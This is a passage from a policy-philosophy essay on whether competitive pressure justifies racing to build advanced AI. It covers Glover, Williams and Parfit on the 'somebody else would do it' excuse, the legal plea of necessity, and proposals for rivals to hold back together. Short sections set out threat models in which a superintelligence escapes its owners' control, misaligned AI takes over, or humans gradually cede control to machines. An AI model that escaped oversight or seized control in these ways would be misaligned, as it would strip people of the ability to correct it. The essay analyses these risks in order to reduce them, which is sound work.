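The calculation so far counts only catastrophe as a harm. Many supporters of the argument would still want to win if the rival were just as careful as we are, because they fear living under its power. Suppose that rule by the rival is one fifth as bad as the catastrophe and that, if no catastrophe happens, the rival has a 50% chance of dominating us when it develops AI alone and a 10% chance when we develop it too. As a share of the harm from a certain catastrophe, the expected harm is then 15% + (0.85 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 23.5%, if we leave AI to the rival, and 10% + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2), or 11.8%, if we continue. Continuing is now better whenever *q* exceeds about 50%, instead of 67%.

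Much depends on what the catastrophe is. If it is human extinction, and we count rule by the rival as a hundredth as bad, the threshold falls only to about 65%. Aschenbrenner would object that a hundredth is too small. Past dictatorships all ended, but he thinks one with perfectly obedient robot police might never end. He says he values democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and a permanent dictatorship would remove the chance to correct mistakes.

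*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* questions whether China's form of government makes it a threat to other countries. The essay argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most. Anthropic's paper partly answers this with evidence of harm abroad, including the hacking of foreign companies and the export of surveillance technology to other autocrats, though these harms fall far short of conquest. Amodei's concession also weakens the case against stopping, because China's government could use AI against its own citizens whether or not America had AI too. Stopping would therefore do little to change that harm, unless an American lead would keep powerful AI out of China's hands altogether.

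A fair comparison also includes the harm our own side might do. Amodei lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. He warns that AI takes so few people to operate that leaders could bypass the soldiers and officials who now stand in their way. This possibility raises *a*, but people who argue only that a worse party would develop the technology first usually leave it out.

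### Staying at the frontier to influence it

A company can make a related argument about its competitors, which is that a careful developer must stay at the frontier because other companies copy the leaders' habits and lawmakers listen to people who build the best systems. Anthropic's paper applies the same reasoning to countries. It argues that the countries that build the most capable systems will shape the rules for them, and that America can best influence Chinese safety practice if it is far ahead. In the inequality, this influence lowers *a* by making other developers' systems safer.

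Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies publish the principles that guide their models and compete to have good ones. His essay gives some evidence on whether this works. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, which in some models account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Some competitors have adopted filters too, though he does not show that they were following Anthropic's example. Others have not, and he worries that companies will remove their filters to save money. He also wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected the chip controls and regulation Anthropic had pushed for, although the transparency laws he favoured had passed in California and New York.

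By September he had more influence over competitors, at least over what they were willing to say. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with his call to slow down, while Trump dismissed the warnings. Sacks, who has also said that every month of America's lead counts, told the executives that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had meanwhile resigned from Anthropic over the danger and was arguing on national television for slowing down. Leaving the company got him a hearing, though probably only because he had worked there.

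The careful company's influence on its rivals has to outweigh the danger it adds. Suppose three other companies each carry a 4% chance of catastrophe, roughly 12% in all, and the careful one would add 2%. Its example would have to cut the others' combined risk by a sixth to offset that, and by more if its presence also makes them hurry. A company that relies on this argument should be able to say what would convince it that its influence was too small, because otherwise it can give the same reason for staying however little the others change.

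### When the rival makes the same argument

Beijing does not see America as the safer developer. After Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, Chinese officials dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. China's leaders could also argue that stopping would hand the technology to a worse rival, but these remarks show only distrust.

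If catastrophe is the only harm, the argument can rarely be sound for both America and China. Suppose each is sure to go ahead if the other stops. Each country's argument then holds only if the world is safer with both developing AI than with the other country doing so alone. Both arguments can hold only if having two developers is safer than having either one alone, perhaps because each keeps the other in check. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 8% with America alone, 15% with China alone and 12% with both. America lowers the chance from 15% to 12% by continuing, but China raises it from 8% to 12%. Chinese officials might swap the 8% and the 15% and reach the opposite conclusion by the same logic, in which case at least one side would be wrong about the facts.

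The argument can be sound for both governments if each counts rule by the other as a harm, because they are then measuring different harms. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if both race and 15% if only one develops AI. Each government also counts the risk of living under the other as equivalent to another 10 percentage points if the other develops AI alone, and 3 points if both race. Stopping while the other continues then totals 25 points and continuing totals 23, so each continues. Neither has made a mistake, but they face a 20% chance of catastrophe that they could have avoided by both stopping. People in other countries face the same 20% risk, and those who fear the two governments equally get nothing in return.

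## The view that competitive pressure does not excuse the developer

People endangered by a race to develop a technology can complain to every developer in it that nobody asked for their consent. Each developer can answer that the danger would exist without its contribution. Moral philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about how much that answer excuses, mostly using examples about chemical weapons and stolen lunches.

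### "If I don't, somebody else will"

In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover published *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, an essay later translated into Polish (Glover, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover mentions a similar defence of British arms sales to apartheid South Africa. He observes that if the argument works in these cases, it works for almost any wrong, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer.

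Glover separates the claim that one person's act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. He challenges the first claim with a story in which 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates, which hold 100 beans each. The villagers go as hungry as the week before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean.

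Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a harm. His principle of divisibility holds that if 100 acts together do a noticeable harm, each has done a hundredth of it. The same principle applies to competing laboratories. If 100 of them each shorten the time left for safety work by three days, no single laboratory has much effect, but together they remove about ten months, and each is responsible for the three days it removed.

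The weapons scientist makes the stronger claim that his act makes no difference at all. His case resembles a vote for a candidate who would have won anyway, where there is no extra effect to divide. Glover thinks two familiar replies to the scientist fail. One is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons had pointed out that this question must describe the scientist's situation fully. It then becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally good candidate would otherwise take it, and the answer is again that nothing would change. Asking the question without considering what other people will do can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff might disarm alone because the world would be better if all countries disarmed.

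The other reply is that it is unfair to leave the effort to others. Glover accepts this when people are pushing a car uphill, because the rest must push harder if one of them stops. He rejects it for voting, because one person's absence doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. An objection in course notes from Pomona College (2019) is that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. In a technology race, the unfairness usually burdens somebody, because a company that keeps developing the technology while its rivals hold back can take their customers.

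Glover gives more weight to side effects. A scientist who turns down the job can look for more useful work, which the other candidate might never have done. He can campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite, and his refusal may make it a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he will have to deceive people every day and may start to do so outside work too. Refusals can also set off what Glover calls a spiral, in which each one makes the next more likely, much as people who sell a currency frighten others into selling it.

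Side effects do not always settle the matter. The scientist may, for example, be obscure and have a large family and no other job offer. When the side effects are too weak, Glover thinks we should accept that the act makes no difference rather than look for an absolute prohibition to condemn it. He adds, in the last line of the essay, that we should sometimes avoid publishing that we have accepted this.

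### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams had already invented a harder case in *Against Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate, can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will go on without George, and that the next candidate would pursue it with much more zeal.

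Glover's scientist can say only that his refusal would achieve nothing, whereas George's refusal would probably lead to more weapons and would leave his family poorer. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, should therefore tell George to accept and find the answer obvious, but Williams doubted that it was even right.

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sets out Williams's two objections to utilitarianism. The first is that it makes people responsible for too much, because it blames them for what others do when they could have prevented it. If the keener chemist develops a worse gas, that is his own decision. The second is that it is incompatible with integrity, by which Williams meant living by the commitments that make a person who he is. George would have to give up a deep conviction merely because another man lacks it. Similarly, a developer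 that justifies its work by what others would do in its place lets its least scrupulous competitor decide what it may do.

Glover replied that when people refuse to take part in something wrong, others often suffer as a result. A villager killed by the gas gets no comfort from knowing that George had nothing to do with it. Glover also thinks we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire a man who cannot bring himself to do something terrible and still think he should have done it.

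This reply is strong when refusing would clearly lead to deaths. In George's case, the harm from refusing depends on how much faster the other chemist would work, which is a guess by a friend who wants George to take the job. Integrity also applies more to people than to organisations. It gives an engineer a good reason to resign from a weapons laboratory, but a company has no conscience or personal history to be true to, so a critic of the company needs another argument.

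### Harms that people do together

Derek Parfit gave an argument for this view in 1984, though it starts from a premise that favours the developer. On his view, an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent acted differently. He imagines 100 miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save the miners. I could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people elsewhere. I should clearly save the ten. By the same reasoning, if somebody is ready to take my place in a weapons laboratory, my working there may harm nobody.

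In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He proposes that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm other people. To avoid implicating everybody, he counts only the acts of the smallest group who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group includes X and Y but not a passer-by.

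Two companies that each build a system able to cause the same disaster are in the position of X and Y. Neither can prevent the disaster by stopping alone, but they could prevent it if both stopped. If Parfit was right, neither company can excuse itself by pointing to its rival, because the rival is another member of the group that does the harm.

Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to sets of acts, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now held that, judged by its actual effects, neither man's shot was wrong, although the two men together had acted wrongly. In his view, whether each man deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe when he fired. If the men had agreed to shoot, each was to blame for the agreement, because it made the other man's shot likely. If they had not agreed, and there was any chance that the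 other man would not shoot, each should have refrained, since that could not have made things worse and might have saved a life.

For a developer, holding back alone may make things worse. Parfit recognised cases like this, in which each person has to estimate what the other will do. Suppose that a disaster with a harm of 100 will happen unless both sides hold back, and that if I hold back alone, the rival's control of the technology adds a further harm of 5. If I race, the harm is 100. If I hold back, it is 0 when the rival also holds back and 105 when it does not. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, whatever I do, holding back is better when

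105 × (1 − *p*) < 100

which is true once *p* exceeds about 5%. If control by the rival would add a harm of 50, *p* must exceed one third.

So even Parfit's later view gives a developer less of an excuse than "they would do it anyway" suggests. When the disaster is much worse than coming second, the developer needs good evidence that the rival is almost certain to go ahead, not just a belief that it probably will.

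### How complete the replacement is

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, has less reason to abstain from developing a dangerous technology if someone else would do the work instead. If an equally skilled person would do the same work at the same speed, abstaining would matter only for its side effects. But few replacements would match the developer's skill and speed.

When engineers refuse to work on a dangerous project, their employer has to offer slightly higher pay to attract others, and at the higher pay it will want slightly fewer people. If a 1% rise in pay draws 1% more people into the field and leads employers to cut 0.5% of posts, then in the standard model of supply and demand each refusal reduces the number of people doing the work by 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or one third of a person. The reduction is close to zero where thousands are qualified and eager, and close to a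 whole person where hardly anyone else has the skill. The argument that somebody else would do the job is therefore weakest for the best researchers, though it is most often needed to excuse their work.

The effect of refusing also depends on where the new recruit comes from. If he leaves a different weapons laboratory, the refusal has slowed that one instead, but if he leaves a hospital, it has done some harm. If a whole company closes and its staff all join a less careful competitor, that competitor may speed up. That risk is a better reason for the company to slow down and keep its staff than to go on at full speed.

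Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, regretted his life's work because of how people might misuse AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. He was probably right that AI would have come without him, though nobody knows how much later. But he called this thought an excuse and a consolation, and did not claim that it made the work right.

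### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought it was necessary, and left when his reason for thinking so no longer held. He told The Independent that he had worked on the bomb so that nobody would use it. He feared that if German scientists built one first, Hitler would use it, and he wanted the Allies to be able to deter him.

In March 1944, General Leslie Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies, according to *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article Rotblat wrote four decades later. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history page, no other scientist left wartime Los Alamos for moral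 reasons.

Several of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but when that justification lapsed they found new reasons to stay, and the project hardly paused. He says the most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or thought that leaving would damage their careers. In his view, most scientists there had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

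Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, which the Americans tested the following July. His example might have had the side effects that Glover describes, but the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons, and Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who did not know that he had left on principle could hardly follow his example.

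Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and the head of the British mission had diplomatic reasons to send home its non-British members. Brown adds that for some years after the war Rotblat continued to teach nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

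Whatever else was on Rotblat's mind, anyone who had joined the Manhattan Project only to get the bomb before Hitler no longer had that reason by the end of 1944. Rotblat later moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries met to discuss nuclear weapons. He never claimed to be immune to the original argument for building the bomb, and admitted that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

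### Betting with other people's lives

So far the question has been whether one developer's act makes a difference. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, asked what anyone may put at risk. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he accepted that we gamble a little with other people's interests in almost everything we do. But he denied that anyone may gamble with everything other people have to make a tolerable life better. When forecasts conflict about a technology that could do harm on that scale, he wanted decision makers to give more weight to the gloomier ones.

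As an exception to his rule, Jonas allowed a statesman to risk his nation's existence to save it from a supreme evil, but not to win it a splendid future. Under his rule, therefore, a developer cannot use economic necessity to justify risking other people's lives for growth, but a government that fears conquest has a much stronger case. The exception does not cover the existence of humanity as a whole, which Jonas thought nobody may ever risk.

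Jonas's preference for gloomy forecasts gives less guidance when every option has one. A supporter of racing can predict a permanent dictatorship if the rival wins, and a patient can predict dying before the cure arrives. He can still rank these forecasts, because he puts human survival above everything else. But his ranking supports stopping only if stopping makes survival more likely, and in a race that again depends on what the rival does.

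Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in some respects more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Their products might copy themselves, and small groups could make them without rare materials or huge factories. Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the search for some kinds of knowledge. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

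The same facts make Joy's remedy difficult, because the easier a technology is to build, the more people have to relinquish it and the less one scientist's oath achieves. Joy saw this, so in addition to personal refusals he wanted inspections of laboratories and companies on a scale nobody had tried.

### What lawyers require of a plea of necessity

When a defendant pleads that he had no choice, English criminal courts accept duress as an excuse only if he acted under a threat of death or serious injury, and they never accept it for murder. A businessman who endangered strangers because he feared losing his market could not use this defence.

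States have a broader plea, with strict conditions. Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) lets a state plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if the act

- is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and
- does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

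A state also loses the plea if the obligation itself rules it out, or if the state contributed to the situation. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the articles, explained in its commentaries (2001) that this contribution must be substantial. It also explained that a lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient, and that cooperation with other states counts as an alternative.

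Argentina tested these conditions after its economy collapsed in 2001. It had attracted foreign investors to its gas industry by promising to calculate gas tariffs in dollars. In January 2002 it abandoned the fixed exchange rate between the peso and the dollar and broke that promise. Two American companies, CMS and LG&E, brought separate claims under the same investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity against both.

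The CMS tribunal rejected the plea in 2005 and awarded the company $133 million. It found that the crisis was severe but short of total collapse, that Argentina had other ways to respond, and that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. The LG&E tribunal reached the opposite conclusion in 2006, although one of its three arbitrators had also sat on the CMS tribunal. It cited unemployment of about 25% and poverty among almost half the population. It accepted that Argentina might have designed its recovery plan in several ways, but thought some such plan was unavoidable. It also required LG&E to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and decided that the company had not done so.

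The two decisions do not test Article 25 alone, because the LG&E tribunal relied mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty and used Article 25 as support. In 2007 a review committee criticised the CMS tribunal for treating the clause and the article as the same thing, though it let the award stand. Even so, the tribunals considered largely the same facts and disagreed about how strictly to read "the only way" and who has to prove what.

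### A technology race under the same conditions

Article 25 applies to a technology race only by analogy. It covers states that break international obligations, whereas many developers are companies, and often no law forbids what they build. A developer could fairly object that lawyers made the conditions severe to stop states from escaping their treaties. But a developer who says it has no acceptable alternative is claiming exactly what the conditions test. If that claim fails, the developer can still argue that its work does more good than harm, but this is a different defence and needs different evidence.

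The "only way" requirement is hard to meet for anyone racing at full speed. Slower development, export controls on chips and an agreement with rivals are all alternatives, and under the Commission's reading they count even if they are expensive. A government that refuses to negotiate cannot show that negotiation would have failed. On the looser LG&E approach, a developer might argue that it needed some programme to answer its rival and should be free to choose the details. That would help to justify having a programme, but its speed could be the detail that makes it dangerous.

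The peril must also be grave and imminent. Domination by a hostile power would qualify, but lower profits would not. A distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain enough, as the International Court of Justice held in 1997 in a case about a dam that Hungary had stopped building on the Danube. The Court found the environmental damage Hungary feared too uncertain and rejected its plea. A developer who forecasts that a rival might gain a decisive lead in five years would face the same difficulty.

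The condition against harming others is the hardest to meet for a developer that admits its technology could kill people around the world. No interest is more essential than survival, and Article 25 does not let a state protect itself by seriously damaging everyone else's safety. The developer's best reply is that its work lowers the total danger, but it can support this claim only by comparing the risks with and without its participation. Unless it can support the claim, it is asking third parties to bear a risk for its own protection.

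Developers differ in how much they have contributed to the competitive pressure. A company that started the race, or sped it up by hiring away a competitor's staff and releasing early, helped create the pressure it cites as an excuse. A late entrant has a better case, though it too gives the others a reason to hurry. Most of the leading companies would probably lose a plea of necessity under the CMS tribunal's approach. The LG&E tribunal's approach would require their critics to prove first who caused the race, and each company would blame the others.

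Even a successful plea of necessity excuses a state only temporarily. The LG&E tribunal excused Argentina only from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, and held it liable for breaches outside those dates. The Commission's articles also leave open whether a state must compensate those it harmed out of necessity. A developer that took the analogy seriously would say in advance what would end the emergency, as the news about Germany did for Rotblat, and would set aside money for the people it might injure in the meantime.

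## The view that rivals can and should hold back together

People who favour coordinated restraint point out that a company might go bankrupt if it stopped alone but might lose very little if its rivals stopped on the same day. They accept that one developer usually cannot escape competitive pressure, but conclude that rivals should remove it together instead of each giving in to it. Some want to prohibit the most dangerous work, and others want only to slow it down.

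### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence using two assumptions borrowed from people who favor racing, such as Aschenbrenner. These are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman say a government would have no reason to race unless both assumptions held. Without claiming that either is true, they argue that anyone who believes both should expect three dangers, which a country would have to survive one after another to win.

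War comes first. If superintelligence would let America disarm China, China has a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. It could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this risk, and find a fault in each:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have nobody to race against.
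- America might hide the project, but the data centres would be enormous, and even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
- China might expect to win, but only if the race were very close, and then America would have no lead to spend on safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they cannot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

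The next danger is losing control of the system. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. It would probably also have to improve very fast to give one country a decisive lead, because rivals would copy or sabotage a slower project. Fast improvement leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and a race moves researchers from safety work to capabilities work.

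Finally, even if a superintelligence obeyed the few people in charge of it, those people would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rushed, secret project without public consent could end democracy at home, which racers usually say they want to protect from a foreign dictatorship.

They concede that racing can still be rational. In their example, America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control of it or dominate America. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build. But if an agreement cut the 20% to 5%, the same government, with the same selfish values, would hold back. It would not have to agree with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than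 to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test.

Katzke and Futerman therefore regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. A government might race for a smaller prize, such as faster growth or better weapons, and a rival would have less reason to go to war over that. They don't object to America seeking a general technological lead, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. The distinction may be hard to keep in practice, because a company that builds a more capable general system every year to preserve its country's lead may reach superintelligence without anyone deciding to race for it.

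### How much the winner would win

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or probably will. They first grant all four and argue that a race would still have greater downsides than its supporters think.

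Many supporters of the race expect technical research to make it safe by solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm, and alignment would remove only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. People could still use obedient AI to seize power, or start a war to stop a rival from getting such AI. A series of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, and competition could push people to gradually hand over control to machines. Preventing these outcomes requires laws, treaties and public debate, and faster AI progress does not by itself speed those up.

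A race also makes alignment harder. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when a system is becoming dangerous, and a warning is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Supporters of faster development answer that safety researchers need advanced AI, both to study and to help with their work. But researchers would get the same systems if development went half as fast, and they would have twice as long to use each one before a more dangerous one replaced it.

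Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner could dominate anyone. A country whose AI is at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. The leader would have to get far ahead and stay there, while its rivals tried to steal its models or damage its data centres. AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third of five security levels, the highest of which means withstanding a determined attack by a leading state. If AI began to improve itself too fast for anyone to catch up, the leader might lose control of it, and then no country would have the advantage. They admit that these arguments are not conclusive, since the leader might, for example, use AI to improve its security.

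Together, the two papers weaken the case for racing, because a decisive advantage would give rivals reason to attack whoever is ahead, and a lesser one would make coming second easier to bear. This reasoning doesn't cover a winner that could bully its neighbours but not threaten a nuclear power, since other powers would have little reason to start a war over that.

On the fourth assumption, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rivals are not certain to race and are less likely to if we hold back. Writing in 2025, they denied that a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries. That evidence is now dated, and a race is harder to calm once it has started than to avoid. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that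 "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

The paper also takes no position on whether to race against a rival who is certain to race whatever we do. Defenders of the necessity argument have exactly this rival in mind, so the paper does not refute them. It does require them to show that their rival will race regardless.

They consider deterrence as one alternative, in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. They think deterrence might gain some time, but it would stop working once developers no longer needed huge data centres, and it might start the war it was meant to prevent. They are more confident about cooperation, which can begin with joint work on safety techniques or on preventing misuse.

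### Prohibition until two conditions hold

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

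More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that they were asking for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

The scientific condition puts the burden of proof on the developer. The public condition addresses the complaint that nobody consulted the people at risk. The institute also says that other AI tools could help solve pressing problems without superintelligence, so a ban would give up only part of the economic gain. But the ban would become permanent if scientists never agreed, and the signatories do not name a treaty or an enforcer, or say what a company should do before a ban exists.

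### Tools for slowing everyone down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that society might then need more time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

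The request is modest, since a government could grant it without slowing anything. It matters because of who signed it. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Amodei, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so some of the people who create the competitive pressure were saying they could not solve the problem alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that the effort would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

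### Amodei's three steps

Two months later Amodei proposed a plan for pacing with three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
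2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help, including an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei describes four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause.

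The first step makes the other steps easier, because companies can trust a shared limit only if someone can check whether their rivals are keeping to it.

Amodei also says he saw little point in a pause when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. Using them to study the dangers of later systems, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

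This is a good reason to doubt that a pause in 2023 would have helped laboratory research, but a weaker reason to think the time would have been useless. Governments could have spent it designing inspections and negotiating, neither of which requires a capable model. The tools that the July signatories found missing might then have existed. Amodei also had doubts beyond whether a pause would be useful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called the technology's progress "inexorable" and wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it".

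Amodei wants America to slow down while denying China chips and guarding against the theft of American models, so that China cannot overtake. Many Americans would refuse to slow down without such controls, but the controls give China less reason to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. According to The New Indian Express, the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) implies that a country that is behind stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. By the Indian newspaper's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

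### Prohibition or a slower pace

Supporters of both policies want rivals to act together, but they disagree about how much time safety requires. Pacing may be enough if researchers need two more years, but it only postpones the danger if they need twenty. Nobody knows how long the work will take, so the signatories of the Statement tie the ban to a result instead of a length of time. Amodei is more hopeful that careful work can make the risk small, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with fixed odds.

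Pacing lets medical and economic gains continue, so fewer people would want to break the agreement, but it also brings every participant closer to superintelligence each year. Governments would have time to respond if a prohibition collapsed while companies were still five years away, but they might have none if a pacing agreement collapsed when companies were six months away. The same evaluators and inspectors could enforce a pacing agreement first and, if necessary, a prohibition later.

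Supporters of this view also disagree about what to do before an agreement exists. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government that expects its rival to race has reason to race too, so it first needs assurance that the rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more weight to the example a country sets, which favours holding back early. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to begin setting standards voluntarily because laws take too long. But he would wait for other companies before limiting the speed of progress.

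### "We will stop if they do"

A developer can call for coordination, carry on at full speed, and blame its rivals for the lack of an agreement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's plan. It argues that Anthropic commits to only one step alone, letting others watch, and that slowing down always depends on someone else. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's worry has not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for his evaluators, but Karpf adds that those supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank.

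In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. An agreement that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve its lead. This is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the limits, but it doesn't imply that limits would be bad.

Anthropic has defended itself by saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. That is probably true of a long, complete pause when competitors are close behind, but it does not rule out a shorter delay that uses up part of a lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes its rivals to pursue it too, and that the company could set a good example from second place.

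A developer may sincerely believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but this objection does not show that coordination is a bad idea. One way to test the developer's sincerity is to ask for a conditional promise, which Katzke and Futerman discuss. A company could promise not to exceed a stated level of capability as long as certain competitors don't either, and let outside evaluators check. If the competitors refused, it would have given up almost nothing. Antitrust law may make such an offer risky in the United States, so the exemption Amodei wants is more than a pretext for delay. But a company could publish the terms it would accept and ask the government for permission to offer them.

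## Valuable technologies that were delayed or abandoned

A plan for rivals to hold back together would do little if people always end up building any technology that benefits them. To test whether they do, researchers have collected cases in which someone had good reason to want a technology but went without it.

### Two collections of cases

The research group AI Impacts keeps a list titled *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Most of its entries are what the group calls resisted technological temptations. *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as technologies that somebody expected to gain substantially from but passed up because of ethical concerns or harm to other people. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study. One of them, Jeffrey Heninger, has finished three cases. The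 list also includes eleven plausible cases that nobody in the group has investigated, such as airships, fracking and ozone-depleting chemicals.

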